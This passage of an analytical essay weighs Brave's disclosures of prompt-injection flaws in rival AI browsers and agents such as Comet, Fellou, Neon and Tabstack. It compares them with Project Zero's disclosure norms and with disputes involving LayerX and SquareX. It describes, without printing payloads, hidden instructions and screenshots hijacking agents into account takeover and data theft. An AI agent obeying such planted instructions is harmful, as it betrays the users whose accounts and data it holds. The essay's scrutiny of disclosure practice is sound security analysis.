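Search Engine Journal noted that Brave published the screenshot and Fellou attacks on October 21, 2025, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas. For a company that wanted attention, that was an ideal day to publish a post about dangerous AI browsers, and the timing was very bad for OpenAI.

The evidence suggests that Brave's publication coincided with OpenAI's launch by chance. According to Opera, the report Brave filed on October 14 already gave October 21 as the planned publication date. Opera had no obvious reason to invent this to help Brave, and it mentioned the date only while explaining its own response. To time its publication to the launch, Brave would have needed to know OpenAI's date at least a week ahead. A leak is possible, but there is no sign of one.

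Brave had more control over the timing of the series as a whole. Its first three posts appeared between August and October 2025, and its own agent followed in December. In all three posts, Chaikin and Sahib mentioned that Brave was working on a safer way to offer agentic browsing. Readers who had read about careless rivals that autumn were likely to be more receptive to a cautious product.

But the same sequence would have occurred if Brave's engineers had studied other agents while building their own, as they said they did. The dates can't show which motive mattered more. Brave also reported the Fellou flaw on August 20, the day it published its first post, but waited two months to make the flaw public. A company interested only in embarrassing competitors could have published it much sooner.

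### Notice periods and the 90-day norm

The best-known standard for disclosure also comes from a company that looks for flaws in its competitors' products. Google's Project Zero team, which searches for security flaws in widely used software, gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. A vendor that is nearly finished can get 14 extra days. The rule is still in use. An entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that the team reported a flaw to Apple on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

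Brave gave every vendor less time than that. Fellou had 62 days, and the vendor in each of the other five cases had less than four weeks. Brave originally planned to give Opera only a week, the deadline Google uses for flaws that criminals are already exploiting. Brave also published sooner after a fix, waiting seven days after its last test of Comet and no more than eight days after Mozilla fixed Tabstack.

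The 30-day wait gives people time to install an update, but it matters less for some of these products. Tabstack runs in the cloud, so Mozilla's fix reached every customer at once. Opera had publicly described the flaw in Neon eight days before Brave did.

The 90 days allowed for a fix are harder to dismiss. Google argues that publishing an unfixed flaw rarely helps attackers, because turning one of its reports into a working attack takes considerable skill and further research, and that opportunistic attackers prefer flaws that need little extra work, such as errors in a product's design. Brave's attacks are much closer to this second kind, because the payloads were short instructions in plain English that anyone could adapt.

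There is a reasonable argument for publishing quickly. Users can protect themselves from prompt injection without waiting for an update, by logging out of important accounts or not using the agent, but only if they know about the danger. A longer wait probably wouldn't have produced a complete fix, since other researchers were still finding ways to hijack Comet months later. This argument supports warning users early more than publishing instructions for the attack.

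Google has tried to separate announcing a flaw from explaining it. Since July 2025, Project Zero has named the affected vendor and product within about a week of each report, without giving technical details (Willis, 2025). Brave did something similar in October 2025, when it said it was withholding a flaw in another browser, which it did not name. The approach works less well for prompt injection. Brave could not have said that Comet had a flaw involving screenshots without giving away much of the attack, and people would have learned little from hearing only that Comet had some prompt injection flaw.

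### Microsoft's complaint against Google

Brave's competitors could have made the same complaint that Microsoft made against Google in January 2015. Google's Project Zero had found a flaw in how Windows handled user profiles at login, and Microsoft had asked Google to wait before publishing it. Project Zero published the details and sample code on January 11, two days before Microsoft's planned fix (Naked Security, 2015).

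In *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Chris Betz, head of Microsoft's security response team, wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He also said it wouldn't be right for Microsoft to find flaws in competitors' products, press for a fix by a certain date and then publish details that attackers could use before the fix was ready.

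Microsoft had an interest in this argument too. If researchers always wait for the vendor, the vendor decides how long customers stay exposed without knowing it. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) accused Microsoft of forcing a "self-serving" disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier, when Microsoft dominated the security business. Google says it followed the vendor-led approach for over a decade before Project Zero, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

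Betz objected to the timing and to Google's motives but did not deny that the flaw existed. Windows was vulnerable whether or not his objections were fair. Google later added its 14-day extension, citing a case in which a scheduled patch was due two days after the deadline.

Brave was more flexible than Google had been, because it held back the Neon attack when Opera asked. Otherwise, the comparison makes Brave look worse. Google announced its deadline in advance and applied it to everyone, so it had little room to choose a date that would hurt a competitor. Brave does not appear to have published a fixed deadline, and its notice periods ranged from a few days to two months.

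Google's Project Zero also investigates Google's own products. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) noted that half the flaws first listed under the new policy were in Google products, and that Project Zero's credibility depended on equal treatment. Brave's series includes no comparable reports on its own products. Project Zero's record on unfixed flaws is also much better. By July 2025 it had published 95 of 2,131 flaws (about 4 percent) without an available patch, while Brave published three of six without recording a fix.

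### When rivals bring out the truth

The economics paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; journal version 1986) examines whether people can rely on information from parties who want to influence them. In its model, the listener can verify what the parties say, so they can withhold facts but can't successfully lie. A well-informed listener who knows what a party wants can assume that anything it omits would hurt its case, and may not need a competing source. Listeners who know less need competition, and even that doesn't generally suffice unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

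Brave would presumably have liked to report that an attack worked nine times out of ten. It gave no success rate for any of the six attacks, so a sceptical reader should assume that at least some of the rates were unimpressive, as Opera's 10 percent suggests. The same reasoning applies to Brave's alignment checker, for which it has published no detection rate.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, use an example to explain why a competitor's research can be valuable. Two companies each sell a drug that works well for one patient in five. Each can publish a test showing which patients its drug would help, or stay silent. Half the customers always buy the drug that looks better for them, and the other half buy a drug only if they have good reason to think it will work.

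| What the companies publish | Company 1's share of customers | Company 2's share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| Only the test of drug 1 | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| Only the test of drug 2 | 40 percent | 20 percent |
| Both tests | 34 percent | 34 percent |

Both companies would do better if both tests were public. But whatever the other does, each gains by keeping its own test secret, so customers learn nothing. If each company can also test the other's drug, each wants to publish that test, and customers learn everything.

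Comet's users learned about the danger of prompt injection in August 2025 from Brave, a company that wanted them to switch browsers. Perplexity's own audit had exposed the danger in April, but it did not become public until February 2026. The MIT AI Agent Index also found no published results from Perplexity's own safety evaluations of Comet.

The drug-test example fails in one important respect, because each test reveals both good and bad results, whereas Brave could publish the attacks that worked and leave out those that didn't. Perplexity would have been glad to announce that Comet had blocked, say, 30 of Brave's payloads, but it may not have known what Brave had tried, so rivalry might not reveal the omission. Rivalry also works only if competitors test each other's products, and none of the companies Brave exposed appears to have published an attack on Brave's agent.

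### What drug trials suggest about Brave's tests

Research on drug trials shows how a company's interest can affect results without anyone inventing data. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs. Two physicians read 30 summaries of company-funded trials without knowing the sponsor or which drug was which. In 27, the result favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on the sponsor.

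The likely causes were mostly subtle. Risperidone's maker tested it at 2 to 6 milligrams a day, while competitors often allowed higher doses that cause more side effects without working better. Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, although 20 was the most effective dose. Others reported favourable results in detail and gave unfavourable ones a sentence at the end. Heres and colleagues stressed that they had no proof these choices changed the outcomes.

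Brave's demonstrations are less vulnerable to this kind of bias. In a trial comparing two drugs, a small change in dose can reverse the result. Brave never published a test of Leo against Comet. It claimed only that an attack could succeed, and one genuine success is enough to prove that.

The warning applies much more strongly to numerical comparisons, including the vendors' own. Lasso, which sells AI security, chose different attacks to test Perplexity's BrowseSafe and got a miss rate more than twice as high as Perplexity did. Each result suited the company that published it. If Brave ever reports that its agent resists injections better than Comet, it will matter who chose the injections.

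### LayerX on Leo and SquareX on Comet

LayerX's page about Leo is an example of a disclosure without evidence. It describes hidden instructions making Leo open a company's internal site, steal patient records or extract a programmer's login token. None of these scenarios comes with a recording, a payload, a date or a report to Brave. The page cites unidentified "real-world research" as confirming the flaw in Leo.

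Some of LayerX's claims conflict with each other. It describes how Leo could fill in and submit a hidden form, then says that Leo mainly summarises pages and that future versions may be able to browse by themselves. It also wrongly calls Anthropic's Claude an open-source model. In a table, LayerX rates Leo's risk at 7.8 out of 10 and Comet's at 8.9 without explaining the scores. The same table lists Comet's resistance to phishing as "low" at 7 percent and Atlas's as "very low" at 10 percent, although a higher figure should mean better resistance. LayerX then recommends its own browser extension.

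Adversa AI cited a LayerX analysis as independent confirmation that hidden text could hijack Leo. If Adversa meant this LayerX page, it had no such confirmation. Leo is probably vulnerable to some injections, as Brave accepts, but the page adds almost no evidence of this.

LayerX had a similar commercial interest when it attacked Comet and Fellou, but those findings are much more useful because it described a specific attack and listed its reports to the vendors. A reader could not have told LayerX's good work from its bad work by authorship alone.

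Perplexity's dispute with SquareX, a browser security firm, is harder to judge. On November 19, 2025, SquareX announced that a function in Comet let one of the browser's built-in extensions run commands on the user's computer. Users couldn't see or disable that extension. To demonstrate the danger, the researchers made a fake copy of another built-in extension, installed it by hand in developer mode and used it to start ransomware.

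A Perplexity spokesperson called SquareX's research "fake security research" and said the scenario was contrived, according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. Perplexity still disabled the function after SquareX published, and confirmed the change in Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, citing an "abundance of caution".

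Each side was probably partly right. The function existed and was powerful enough that Perplexity switched it off. But an attacker first had to gain access some other way, such as by persuading the user to install malware or breaking into Perplexity's site. SquareX replied that it had installed the extension by hand only to show what the function could do.

Other disagreements are about facts. Perplexity said users must consent before Comet runs local commands, while SquareX said its researchers never saw a consent request. SquareX also said Perplexity had ignored its report of November 4. Perplexity said it had been unable to open the report and had asked for access. SquareX said outside researchers had repeated the attack, but didn't name them.

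The dispute shows that a fix alone is weaker confirmation than it seems, because a company may remove a feature to avoid trouble without agreeing with the researchers about the danger. Opera and Mozilla went further and said that Brave's attacks had worked.

### Questions to ask of a competitor's disclosure

1. Has anyone with a different interest confirmed the attack? Opera, Mozilla and Perplexity confirmed one attack each. Nobody has publicly confirmed the Comet screenshot attack or Brave's particular attack on Fellou.

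2. Could another team repeat the test? For Tabstack, Brave printed the full payload and named the service's endpoint, so another team knows exactly what to send. But Mozilla had fixed the flaw before the post appeared, so outsiders could use the payload only to check the fix. For the browsers, Brave showed the attacks but left out the versions and models.

3. Did the researchers report their failures? Brave mentioned that Fellou resisted some hidden text. It reported no other failed attack and no number of attempts.

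4. Did they test their own product in the same way? Brave has published no such test. It could answer much of the suspicion about its motives by running the same payloads against its own agent, logged in to the same kinds of accounts, and publishing every result.

5. Did the vendor have a fair chance to fix the flaw and reply? Mozilla did, and it also checked Brave's text before publication. Opera did in the end, because Brave agreed to wait. Perplexity had less than three weeks for the screenshot attack, and Cotypist's developers had about a week at most.

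6. Did the researchers carry out the harm they warn about? Only in part. Brave did take over a Perplexity account, but its warnings about banks and medical records are predictions, and a reader should give them less weight than the recordings.
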